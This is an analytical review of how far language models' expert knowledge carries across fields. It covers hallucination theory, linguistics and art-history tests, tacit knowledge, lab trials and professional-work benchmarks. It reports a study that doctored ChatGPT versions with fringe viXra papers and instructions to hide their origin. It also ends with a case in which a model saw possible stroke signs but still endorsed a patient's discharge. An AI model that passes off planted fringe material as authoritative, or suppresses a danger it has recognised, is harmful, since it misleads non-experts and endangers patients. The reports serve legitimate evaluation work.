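A model's stated confidence is an imperfect guide to whether its answer is right. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had 12 models rate their own answers on 38 kinds of task and found that they were overconfident. The models' ratings of how much effort a task had taken usually predicted failure better. On tasks that mainly require recall, however, confidence and ability ratings were more informative.

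### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces guessing to both pretraining and post-training. Its pretraining argument concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays.

Suppose that the training text contains *N* statements of such facts, and that a share *s* of them state a fact that appears nowhere else in the text. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%, the pretrained model's error rate on questions from the same source satisfies

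error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

This means the share of the model's answers that are false is at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. The other terms are usually small corrections. *m* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and *δ* measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the real frequencies.

If 20% of a billion statements about birthdays are one-offs, then *s* is 0.2. A birthday has 364 possible wrong answers, so 2/*m* is about 0.005, and the term with *N* is also about 0.005. The model will therefore get at least 19% of birthdays wrong, less *δ*.

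The reasoning goes back to a method Alan Turing devised for estimating how much a sample has missed. A birdwatcher who has seen many species only once has probably missed many others. Similarly, if a fifth of the statements about birthdays appear only once, about a fifth of new questions will concern people whose birthdays the model has never read. It can only guess these dates, and nearly every guess will be wrong.

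A model could avoid these errors by declining to answer, but pretraining does little to teach this. In ordinary text, the words "was born on" come before a date and hardly ever before an admission of ignorance. A model that declined every question would make no errors, and the bound allows this because the model's probabilities would be far from the frequencies in the text, making *δ* large. The bound therefore requires errors from a model that has learned those frequencies well in pretraining, but post-training can then teach the model to decline.

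Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have had little incentive to teach models to admit when they don't know, because most tests reward guessing. They examined ten widely used tests, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores higher on average than declining to answer.

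A penalty for wrong answers changes when a model should guess. If a wrong answer loses *L* points and the model is right with probability *p*, answering scores *p* − *L* × (1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). With no penalty, the model should always guess. With AA-Omniscience's penalty of 1 point, it should guess only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and a penalty of 9 points would raise that threshold to 90%. Kalai and colleagues propose that exams state the penalty in their instructions, so that a model can adjust how cautious it is.

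Later results fit the idea that guessing depends heavily on post-training. Jackson and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not consistently less prone to hallucinate. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate on the original exam fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra at max effort, with no loss of accuracy. But these results don't establish that exam scoring caused the guessing, since companies rarely disclose what they reward in post-training.

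The bound also gives a reason to expect differences between fields. The share of facts that appear only once is probably low in introductory economics, which hundreds of textbooks repeat, and high in local history or the classification of beetles. This problem affects mathematics less, because models can derive some of what they haven't read.

### Art history

Researchers have measured models' knowledge of art history, but only at school level. *EduArt* (Spinaci, Klic and Colavizza, 2026) tested 12 models on 871 questions from Italian secondary-school exercises on Renaissance painting and from the American Advanced Placement exam, which high-school students take for college credit. Half of the questions included an image. Six models scored above 90% on multiple-choice questions with one right answer.

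Several models did far worse in formats other than multiple choice. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95% on multiple choice but correctly filled only 24% of the gaps in a text when it had no list of words to choose from. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94% on multiple choice but 6% on finding the incorrect words in a passage. Spinaci and colleagues conclude that having art-historical knowledge and being able to use it are distinct capabilities.

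The figures don't fully support that conclusion. All the questions in the other formats were in Italian, so we can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the language. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 79% on finding wrong words, although it was only about a point better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 at multiple choice. Asking for a short justification changed some models' scores on one gap-filling format by 35 points or more, in both directions. Much of the gap may come from how a model handles an unusual task rather than from what it knows about painting.

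Spinaci and colleagues found that the odds of a correct answer were about a quarter lower when a question had an image, after adjusting for format, language and model. The reproductions were small, so better ones might reduce the effect. But art historians also study brushwork and surface, and a model that learned about a painting mainly from descriptions has only what the writers chose to mention.

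So far there are mostly arguments, rather than test results, about whether models' knowledge is equally good in every field at doctoral level. Spinaci and colleagues chose school questions because they have agreed answers, whereas specialists often disagree about matters such as who painted a picture. An exam with an answer key can't test a model's judgment on questions the field hasn't settled.

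### The grammar of less-documented languages

The clearest measurement of uneven knowledge within one field comes from linguistics. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (Arčon, Klemen and colleagues, 2026) tests models with multiple-choice questions about 2,660 languages, drawn from the World Atlas of Language Structures, a database compiled by specialists. One question is whether a language uses the same word for "hand" and "arm".

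GPT-4o did best, with an average accuracy of 37% across the 192 grammatical features in the database. That is better than random guessing, which would have scored 23%, but worse than always giving the most common answer worldwide for each feature, which would have scored 54% and requires no knowledge of any particular language.

Accuracy varied widely between languages. Among 100 languages for which the database is fairly complete, GPT-4o correctly answered 70% of the questions about English but only 25% of those about Maricopa, a language of Arizona. Accuracy rose with a language's digital presence, with a rank correlation of 0.73 (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). The size of a language's Wikipedia and the amount of annotated text available predicted accuracy better than its family or region did.

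One would expect this pattern if models learn best what many documents repeat. The atlas is online, so its answers may well have been in the training text, but it may be one of very few sources on an obscure language. A general linguistics exam could easily leave the problem undetected, because a model can explain what a case marker is and still fail to identify which languages have one.

Arčon and colleagues tested only three models, all from 2024 or early 2025, and today's models probably do better. The study can't show whether the gap between English and Maricopa has narrowed since.

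### Regional practice

Claims about how well models know regional practice, such as when farmers in a particular valley sow barley or how a local court handles evictions, still rest on argument rather than test results. Liang and colleagues' explanation of the agriculture scores is a guess, and their exam can't test it because it is based on university textbooks, which mostly leave out local practice. AA-Omniscience is entirely in English and draws heavily on sources from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries, so a good score in law is weak evidence that a model knows the law of Paraguay.

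The argument is still plausible, because much regional knowledge appears only in leaflets, local newspapers and official circulars, often in languages with little text online, and some of it has never been written down. The results for grammar show how large the effect of scarce text can be, but they come from a different subject and from older models.

### Paywalled and proprietary literature

Developers seldom disclose which journals and databases they train on. Some academic publishers have licensed their articles to AI companies, but other material, such as a chipmaker's production records, may never leave the firm that owns it. A model trained on only the free abstract of a paper may learn the main result but not the conditions under which it holds, and specialists often need to know the conditions more than the result.

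This, too, has been argued but not measured. AA-Omniscience can't settle it, because its questions come from authoritative published sources. Smith and colleagues' study of scholarly references can't either, because titles, authors and years are free to read even when the paper isn't. To test it directly, researchers could pair free and paywalled papers with similar topics, dates and citation counts, then ask models about details that appear only in the full text.

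Such a gap would affect some fields more than others. Physicists and computer scientists post most of their papers online for free, while much work in law and the humanities appears in books and subscription databases. Models may therefore know other fields less well than their strong results on physics exams suggest.

### Results newer than the training data

A model's cutoff, the date its training text ends, limits what the model knows, but the main exams hardly test how much this matters. Fewer than 2% of the original AA-Omniscience questions (under 120) were about facts that first became public in 2025.

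Coverage of the months just before the training cutoff is probably also thin, because the reviews and textbooks that repeat a new result come years after the first paper.

Search fills this gap only if something prompts the model to look. If a new trial has overturned a standard treatment, a model that learned the old recommendation from hundreds of documents may answer without checking. The risk is small in the study of Latin verse, where little usually changes in a year. In AI research, a model whose knowledge is ten months old may recommend a method that specialists have abandoned.

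## What do experts know that is not written down?

A model could close many of the gaps in its knowledge by training on more text, but experts also know things that nobody has written down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell".

One of Polanyi's examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the curve pushes the bicycle upright again. For a given angle of imbalance, the sharpness of the curve has to vary with the inverse square of the speed, so a cyclist going half as fast has to turn four times as sharply. Almost no cyclist knows this rule, and nobody could learn to ride by memorising it. A language model can state the rule and even derive it, but it has never had to balance.

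People also pick up much of this knowledge without planning to. In *The Making of a Biosafety Officer*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a safety specialist uses Polanyi's term "tacit knowledge" for what they learned over nearly three decades in various laboratories. If a large part of expertise is learned this way, no amount of reading can make a model an expert.

### Unsaid, in the body, or in the community

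The sociologist Harry Collins, who has spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists, divided tacit knowledge into three kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010).

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but haven't, perhaps because they are keeping it secret or don't realise that it matters. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, give the example of an early gas laser. Scientists who worked from the circuit diagram would naturally put its heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser didn't work. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down, just above the electrode. This kept the connecting wire short and its inductance (its opposition to changes in current) low. They could do this without knowing why it worked, and the explanation became common knowledge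 only later.

Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like a cyclist's balance. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part in that community. Collins's example is cycling in traffic, which requires understanding what drivers expect, and this differs from city to city.

Collins doesn't regard somatic tacit knowledge as a deep obstacle for machines, because a machine with fast enough sensors and motors could balance a bicycle by following Polanyi's rule. Relational knowledge stops being tacit once somebody writes it down, although Collins and Thorne point out that more keeps forming as science advances. Collins thinks machines can't get the collective kind without joining a society.

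A model that reasons well enough can also infer some unwritten knowledge from what is written. For example, inductance was in physics textbooks long before anyone built this laser, and Collins and Thorne think the inventor of the upside-down mounting probably had inductance in mind. A careful reader of the circuit diagram could therefore have worked out that a long wire would cause trouble.

### Talking like an expert

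In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), Collins and the sociologist Robert Evans distinguish two abilities that usually go together. Contributory expertise is the ability to do a specialty's work. Interactional expertise is the ability to talk about that work as its practitioners do, which includes following an argument about a proposed experiment and spotting its flaws.

Collins is not a physicist but can talk about physics like one. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) reports that Collins has twice passed an Imitation Game, in which a judge questions a real member of a group and someone pretending to be one, and tries to tell them apart.

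Language models are a natural test of this distinction because they learn mostly from language. If interactional expertise comes from language alone, a model that has read enough should have it, even if it can't do practical work such as aligning a mirror. Collins answers that the model would need the language specialists use with each other, which is mostly spoken in small-group conversations, and a model gets only what they write.

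Collins gave a panel of models some questions that a physicist in the field would find odd. In one prompt, Collins claimed that LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of 10, and asked for a paper reporting the discovery. Only one or two models identified the neutron star's mass as impossible, since the limit is about 2.5 solar masses. None identified the other error, that LIGO couldn't have detected such a heavy pair because the waves' frequency would be too low.

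This result is poor, but it doesn't clearly show that the models lacked unwritten knowledge. As two non-spinning bodies spiral together, the frequency of their gravitational waves rises to about 4,400 hertz divided by their total mass in solar masses, which here is 4.4 hertz. LIGO detects very little below 10 hertz. Both facts are in the published literature, so a model could have caught the mistake from text alone. The prompt also asked the models to write up the discovery, not to say whether it was possible. Specialists notice the problem at once because they talk about LIGO's frequency range all the time. The models may have stored the facts but failed to recall them.

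### The paper that physicists didn't read

Collins and Thorne's main argument starts from a study that Collins published in 2014. Collins sent a few gravitational-wave physicists a paper in which a physics professor attacked the standard design of their detectors. One remarked that the author "knows how to write a scientific paper", but they all decided not to study the paper further.

Their reasons had little to do with the equations. They had never heard of the journal or the author, who had achieved little in science. The journal and the paper repeatedly cited the same small group of people, and the style seemed off. The paper also looked like another attack on relativity, a dispute that physicists consider settled long ago. Collins added that their training had taught them where to direct their attention.

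Scientists can't read everything, so they have to judge which papers to take seriously. Collins and Thorne argue that these judgments depend on knowing what the community currently takes seriously, which people learn by talking to other members. Language models have no access to those conversations. Collins and Thorne concede that models might still reach the same judgments, because mainstream papers rarely cite fringe journals. But they object that a filter based on citation statistics would also reject every radical new idea. Physicists sometimes consider such an idea because they respect the person who proposed it. They paid attention to Joe Weber for this reason when he claimed that an older type of detector was orders of magnitude more sensitive than people had believed.

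Much of this list is not tacit enough to support the argument. A model with a search engine can check an author's record, a journal's standing and who cites whom. Collins has also published the list, so a model can now read the criteria. It is harder to write down how to weigh them, such as how much Weber's earlier work should count in favor of an implausible claim.

The argument also requires that conversation be the only way to learn these judgments, which doesn't follow from the fact that physicists learn them that way. Collins and Thorne could have tested this by giving a model the fringe paper and asking whether the paper deserved a specialist's time, but they tested models with a puzzle instead.

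### A game show after the apocalypse

In the Monty Hall problem, a game show has a car behind one of three doors and goats behind the other two. The contestant picks door A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door C to reveal a goat and offers to let the contestant switch to B. The contestant should switch, because A still has a 1/3 chance of hiding the car, which leaves 2/3 for B.

In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass. ChatGPT still recommended switching doors, although the contestant could see the car. About a year later, it answered correctly. Collins and Thorne attribute the change to online discussion of Fraser's puzzle, or to developers who corrected the answer by hand, rather than to better reasoning.

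Collins and Thorne wrote a new version of the Monty Hall problem, in which the few survivors of an apocalypse play the game with a car and two goats, and the contestant has to decide whether to switch boxes. In late April 2025 they gave it to 20 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all 20 recommended switching. They also received replies from 14 people and included ten in their count. All ten people considered that a survivor might prefer a goat. One wanted to switch to box C, where a goat was already visible. If that isn't allowed, staying with the original choice, box A, gives a 2/3 chance of a goat.

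The study's design exaggerates the contrast between people and models. Collins and Thorne first explained the original problem and its solution to the people, which may have encouraged them to look for a twist. They then excluded four replies, two that said only yes or no and two that disputed the original solution. On a stricter count, 10 of 14 people mentioned the goat's value and no model did. That is still a large difference, though some of the ten got the probabilities wrong.

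A bigger problem for Collins and Thorne's explanation is a result they report themselves. Collins also tried a version with ordinary doors in which the goats defecate on their way into the boxes, leaving a trail, and ChatGPT handled it perfectly. They call this a puzzle, and their explanation doesn't easily account for it, because people had presumably discussed glass doors online but not this version. Their statement that models fail as soon as a question is of a new kind is also hard to reconcile with the physics exam in which GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems.

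They can respond to the exam because they make an exception for "hypernormal" science, in which researchers agree so completely about methods and assumptions that progress consists of solving set puzzles. They expect machines to do well there. A calculation with one right answer may qualify as hypernormal. But the more of science they count as hypernormal, the less their argument limits what models can do.

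They also predict that models will solve the apocalypse puzzle within a year or two, once people have written about it. The prediction is a weak test, because anyone who thinks models are getting better at reasoning would predict the same. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations only with an unpublished puzzle, and they would need a new one for each test.

Collins and Thorne make a more durable point about what they call overshadowing, in which a model gives the answer to a famous problem and overlooks the details of the one it was asked. In an example they cite, someone told GPT-4o that a dead cat had been put into Schrödinger's box and asked for the probability that it was alive. GPT-4o answered 50%. Models of 2026 are much better, but GPT-5.6 Sol made the same kind of error on the harder problem of the exploding projectile, when it applied a standard rule to a case the rule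 doesn't cover.

Collins and Thorne conclude that "the intelligence is in the humans, not the LLMs". In their view, models are at PhD level when they search the literature but not when a task requires original thought. However, they decline to discuss whether human understanding also consists of absorbing what a society has worked out. Without an answer, their conclusion is mainly about who deserves credit for a correct answer, which matters less to a patient with a rare disease than whether the answer is correct.

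### Models loaded with fringe papers

Collins and colleagues tested how easily someone could get a model to promote fringe physics. They built two custom versions of ChatGPT using GPT-5.1, one on gravitational waves and the other on the fine-structure constant, a number close to 1/137 that sets the strength of the electromagnetic force. Two physics professors on the team chose ten papers for each from viXra, a website for work outside the mainstream. Choosing them took about ten hours per subject. The team uploaded the papers and told the models to treat them as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that led back to viXra.

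The professors then marked the answers out of ten. On six questions about gravitational waves, ordinary ChatGPT averaged 7.9 and the fringe version 1.4. On five questions about the fine-structure constant, ordinary ChatGPT averaged 7.8, while the fringe version got zero from both professors on three of them. For example, it claimed that the constant can be derived from the mathematics of packing objects tightly, but this has no theoretical basis. The answers were fluent and detailed, and the team members who weren't physicists said they couldn't have told the difference without help.

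This is good evidence that fluency doesn't indicate expertise, and that someone outside a field can't tell a sound model from a doctored one. It is weaker evidence that models lack a physicist's judgment about what to ignore, because the team had told the models not to use whatever judgment they had. A physicist who followed the same instructions would have written similar nonsense. The ordinary version's scores suggest that training on text is enough for a model to keep fringe ideas out of its answers on settled questions.

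The hard cases are unsettled questions on which specialists have formed a view but haven't published it. However well a model reasons, it can't work out what two physicists agreed over lunch without access to what they said. Collins and Thorne accept that models may soon learn from speech, and can imagine one joining a group of physicists as Collins did. They think it would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics, which Collins lacks too. They also worry that a model would absorb speech indiscriminately, whereas scientists carefully control who takes part in their discussions.

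### Troubleshooting on paper

Collins and Thorne give molecular biology as an example of a hypernormal science. If they are right, the field's unwritten knowledge should consist mostly of manual skill or things nobody has bothered to say. Laboratory evidence can show how much this knowledge matters.

One way to test for unwritten knowledge is to ask written questions about experiments that have gone wrong, as the Virology Capabilities Test does. Virologists averaged 22% on questions matched to their specialties. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists, according to METR (2026).

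The experts' score understates their knowledge because a question counts as correct only if the person picks out every true statement in a list. Someone who judges each statement correctly 75% of the time will get a five-statement question right only about 24% of the time (0.75⁵). So the virologists may have known most of the material on the test, although o3 still scored higher.

Experts did better on another test, ProtocolQA, which covers how to fix a written laboratory procedure that has failed. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex scored 44%, against an expert baseline of 54%. That model is newer than o3, so progress over time doesn't explain the difference between the tests. Written troubleshooting apparently involves several skills, and a model that beats experts on one test may not beat them on another.

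Both tests also describe the problem in advance. In a laboratory, someone first has to notice that something is wrong and then decide what to try. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests that decision with private records from real projects in drug discovery and genomics. For each of 20 decisions, an agent (a model that uses tools to work through a task) gets the records as they stood at the time and has to choose the next step. The researchers check its answer against 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory decided.

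GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, each plus or minus about 8 points. Another experienced biologist might have made different choices from the same records, so the agents' choices that didn't meet the criteria weren't necessarily bad. But Reilly and colleagues found that the agents usually interpreted the earlier experiments well but rarely picked the right next one. They also found that a one-sentence hint was enough to show that the agents had the necessary knowledge.

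That last finding matters for the debate about tacit knowledge because a short hint shouldn't have helped much if the agents had lacked some unwritten fact. They seem to have lacked a sense of which of the many things they knew was important at that moment. Experts acquire this sense through years of practice, and it is probably a large part of what people mean by experience.

### Novices in a laboratory

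The largest test of whether a model's knowledge helps with laboratory work is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the leading models of the time as well as the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants received goals, such as keeping human cells alive and growing, and had to work out how to reach them without being taught any techniques.

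The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. In the table, *P* is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the models if they made no difference.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) | 0.76 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.06 |
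| Growing cells, those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.03 |

So few people completed all three core tasks that the main comparison is almost uninformative. Two more successes in the group with models would have raised its success rate to 7.8% and put it ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, they estimate the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

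In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers combined all five of the trial's tasks to get a more sensitive estimate. It suggests that access to models makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models moderately hindering novices or more than doubling their chances. The group with models had a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

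Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may teach sterile technique, or how healthy cells look, better than text. Over the eight weeks, people who had models became less convinced that the models helped, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans challenged the conclusion that the models had the book knowledge and the novices lacked the manual skill. They went through the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, and looked at the DNA task, in which people first had to choose the right pieces from a list. This step can be done at a desk. The original analysis counted 56 people in the group with models as having requested the right materials, and only 12 of them finished the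 task, so manual skill looked like the obstacle.

But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used a combination and a method that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded at the manual stage, compared with 21% of all 56. Many of the other 27 had failed at something a model should have been able to tell them. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 avoid several of the mistakes that 2025 models made.

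The 41% may be too high as an estimate for everyone, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers. And 17 of the 29 still failed, so bench skill, or something else that the models didn't supply, remained a serious obstacle. But the pattern across tasks is the reverse of what we would expect if tacit skill were the main obstacle. More than half of the novices managed to grow cells using only the internet, though this was expected to depend heavily on tacit skill, while most people failed a task that included a step consisting entirely of comparing sequences of letters.

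METR points out that such a trial measures what a model can do together with how well participants use it. For instance, 40% of those with access never uploaded a photograph. The trial is therefore evidence about beginners using mid-2025 models. We can't infer from it how much an experienced biologist would gain, or how much of a biologist's knowledge the models had.

### Writing it down, filming it, automating it

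Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, makes the traditional case that laboratory skills come from hands-on mentorship, not from reading the internet. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the term groups together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can recognise common failures after weeks to months. They estimate that adapting a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and that diagnosing a failure that no document covers takes years. These estimates come from their own team's experience, but they fit well with the novices' success at growing cells.

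On this view, hand skills are the easy part, and experts' lasting advantage is judgment. The specialists developers pay to write training material can put some of that judgment into words. They will probably do best with relational knowledge, including the small decisions that, according to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), never reach a paper's methods section. But the people who copied the working laser would probably not have thought to mention where the capacitor was.

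A photograph of the laser would have shown it, because pictures and recordings capture details that an expert doesn't think to mention. That may be why the novices valued YouTube so highly. But scientific papers mostly include the good images. In November 2026 OpenAI published a test of 100 routine tasks on raw laboratory data because, as *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains, tests built from published figures may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous images that are part of everyday work. A model trained mainly on published figures has likewise had little practice with the failures that take up much of a working scientist's week.

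Robots could supply some of the missing knowledge, because an automated laboratory can log every movement and result, including the failures. A robot also doesn't need a technician's touch if it can measure a volume or a force directly, which is why Collins doesn't treat bodily skill as a deep obstacle. But people still have to step in. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) reports on laboratories where machines work around the clock and graduate students fix them remotely. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall) covers a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

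None of this gives a model access to what specialists say to each other in private. The obstacle there is more social than technical. A research group could record its meetings and train a model on them, but its members would have to agree, and they might be less frank about a colleague's results if they knew the recordings would be used this way.

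## Does the knowledge carry over into professional work?

Tax has both tests that require an answer and tests that require finished work, so it is a good field for comparing the two. In Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, models answer research questions like those a large company's tax department handles. The best model scored about 78% in September 2026. The tax test in Surge AI's *DAYJOB* series has 50 assignments with 1,789 files in total. An agent gets a client's records, has to look for issues the client may have overlooked, and produces the tax work. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of its attempts.

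The two tests cover different kinds of tax and count success differently, so these results don't mean that models can apply only a seventh of the tax law they know. In Surge AI's test, an attempt passes only if it meets at least 95% of a long list of requirements.

### How rubric grading works

A credit report or a treatment plan has no single right answer, so most tests of finished work use a rubric, which is a list of things that good work must contain or avoid. Experts write the list, and a judge, usually a language model, checks the work against each item. If item *i* is worth *w*ᵢ points, and *x*ᵢ is 1 when the work meets it and 0 otherwise, then

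score = Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

*Xpertbench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese technology company ByteDance, includes a task in which a credit analyst compares the 2023 finances of two American arms makers, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. The rubric has 12 items worth 105 points. Suppose a model does well on everything except cash flow.

| What the report must contain | Points | Earned |
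|---|---|---|
| New orders relative to sales at both firms, and what the ratio means | 30 | 30 |
| The most profitable division of each firm, and its profit margin | 40 | 40 |
| A comparison of those two divisions | 7 | 7 |
| The share of profit each firm turns into cash, and which does better | 21 | 0 |
| A summary of what drove the differences | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 105 | 84 |

The report earns 84 of 105 points, or 80%. To pass at 95%, it could lose at most 5.25 points. Every item is worth at least 7, so missing even one would fail the report. The model missed three items, but one wrong cash flow formula could have caused all three.

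Both numbers are useful. An analyst who wants a draft to correct would be happy with the 80% report, but a committee about to act on it also needs the cash flow to be right.

### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's main test of professional work, compares models directly with people. The researchers collected 1,320 tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, who had 14 years of experience on average. These occupations have among the highest total wages of those done mostly on a computer. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked the professional's work against the models' without being told which was which.

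Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the original study, where graders rated its work at least as good as the professional's 47.6% of the time. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) examines that result. OpenAI's updated results put the top model at about 74%. Artificial Analysis now runs a version in which a language model compares the models' work. Claude Opus 5.5 leads it with a rating of 1866, but the rating only compares models with each other, so we can't convert it into a success rate against professionals.

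GDPval's great strength is that it compares models with people, though the graders' preferences are noisy. Two experts agreed only 71% of the time. When new experts reviewed the work on which GPT-5 had lost, they preferred the model's version in about 23% of cases. They rated about 29% of the losses as bad or worse, including 3% as catastrophic, a category that covers errors such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. They most often judged the model's work usable but weaker than the human's.

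Somebody has to check a model's work even if serious errors are rare. GPT-5 finished tasks 90 times faster than the professionals, but reviewing its work took an expert 109 minutes on average, and the expert had to redo the task if the work wasn't good enough. Including that time, Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that trying GPT-5 once made the expert only 1.12 times faster. Better models would increase this speedup, but somebody would still have to review their work.

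GDPval also makes it easier than usual to work out what the job requires. The requests in the public tasks average 337 words and explain what to produce. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length, leaving out hints such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. GDPval also excludes tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or talking to other people. The result is strong evidence that models can apply professional knowledge when somebody has already defined the job well, but much weaker evidence about how they perform without that guidance.

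### Different leaders in different fields

Xpertbench, published in April 2026, is more useful for comparing fields. It has 1,346 tasks, but the reported scores come from 245 for which experts had first graded a reference model's work and explained their decisions. The judge receives that graded example before scoring any other work. These are the average shares of points earned by the three best models.

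| Field | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Doubao 2.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 73.3% | 84.7% | 73.8% |
| Law | 65.5% | 64.8% | 65.1% |
| Education | 58.0% | 59.3% | 55.4% |
| Engineering and applied sciences | 49.6% | 42.8% | 44.9% |
| Humanities and social sciences | 83.0% | 80.6% | 80.1% |
| All 245 tasks | 66.2% | 64.8% | 64.5% |

GPT-5.4 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 11 points in finance and trails it by 7 in engineering, so someone choosing a model by its overall score could easily pick the wrong one for their field. The differences in law are too small to be meaningful, because the 245 tasks are spread over seven fields, two of which had too few tasks to report separately. As with exams, a low score in engineering may only mean that the engineering tasks were harder. Liu and colleagues also preferred tasks that the models of the time found difficult, which lowers every score.

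A similar pattern appears within law. In May 2026, *Legal Agent Benchmark initial results*, from the legal software company Harvey, found that no model led in every practice area.

### Short requests and full folders

The healthcare and finance tests in Surge AI's series are closer to how a colleague would hand over work. Finley, Panavas and colleagues (2026) describe 50 healthcare tasks and 80 finance tasks in *DAYJOB*. They estimate that a professional would need an average of about 14 hours for each healthcare task and 17 for each finance task. The requests are short, averaging 49 words in healthcare and 81 in finance, but they come with an average of 20 or more files each, some of them irrelevant or out of date.

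In one task, the agent has to check whether anything should stop a fund's first reports from going out to a new client. The request doesn't mention prices, but someone has typed in share prices by hand from a Bloomberg screen. The screen shows one price in South African cents, and the fund's system treats it as rand. A rand is worth 100 cents, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears as $26 million.

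Claude Opus 5.5 did best in both fields in September 2026. The table gives the share of its attempts that passed under stricter and looser rules.

| Rule for passing | Healthcare | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Meet every item | 24.7% | 23.9% |
| Miss at most one | 37.8% | 32.9% |
| Meet at least 90% | 62.4% | 58.3% |

GPT-6 Astra came second under the strictest rule, with pass rates of 11.6% in healthcare and 21.5% in finance. The median pass rates across the 30 models and settings tested were 0.6% in healthcare and 2.5% in finance.

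The strict rule explains part of these low scores, but many attempts also had serious gaps. The typical rubric has about 50 items, and a model that met each one 97% of the time, with independent misses, would meet all 50 in only 22% of attempts (0.97⁵⁰), which is close to Claude Opus 5.5's score. But such a model would almost never miss more than a tenth of the items, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in about 40% of its attempts. Its misses must come in clusters, as one would expect if an agent sometimes misunderstands the situation and gets everything that follows wrong.

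Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48.3% in healthcare and 42.5% in finance on Surge AI's later leaderboard. These scores probably use the 95% threshold, since they fall between the last two rows of the table. At that threshold, the model passed only 9.2% of attempts in tax, just behind Claude Sonnet 5.5. Either the tax assignments are much harder or their rubrics are more demanding.

### Lacking knowledge and failing to use it

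A model that fails at a professional task may lack the relevant knowledge, or it may have the knowledge and not apply it. One way to tell is to ask it directly about the point it missed. A wrong answer means it lacks the knowledge, and a correct one means it failed to apply what it knew, as happened with the laboratory agents that needed only a one-sentence hint.

One of the clearest examples of a model failing to apply its knowledge comes from a medical task. A clinician in urgent care wants a quick reading of some lab results before sending a patient home with steroids for Bell's palsy, a usually harmless weakness of the face. The chart also records neck pain after moving heavy furniture and slightly slurred speech, which can be signs of a torn artery and a stroke. In its reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that facial weakness together with neck pain could have a vascular cause. It then wrote,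 "I shouldn't question the diagnosis unless necessary", and called the discharge reasonable. Training on more medical text wouldn't have fixed this, because the model had already identified the danger.

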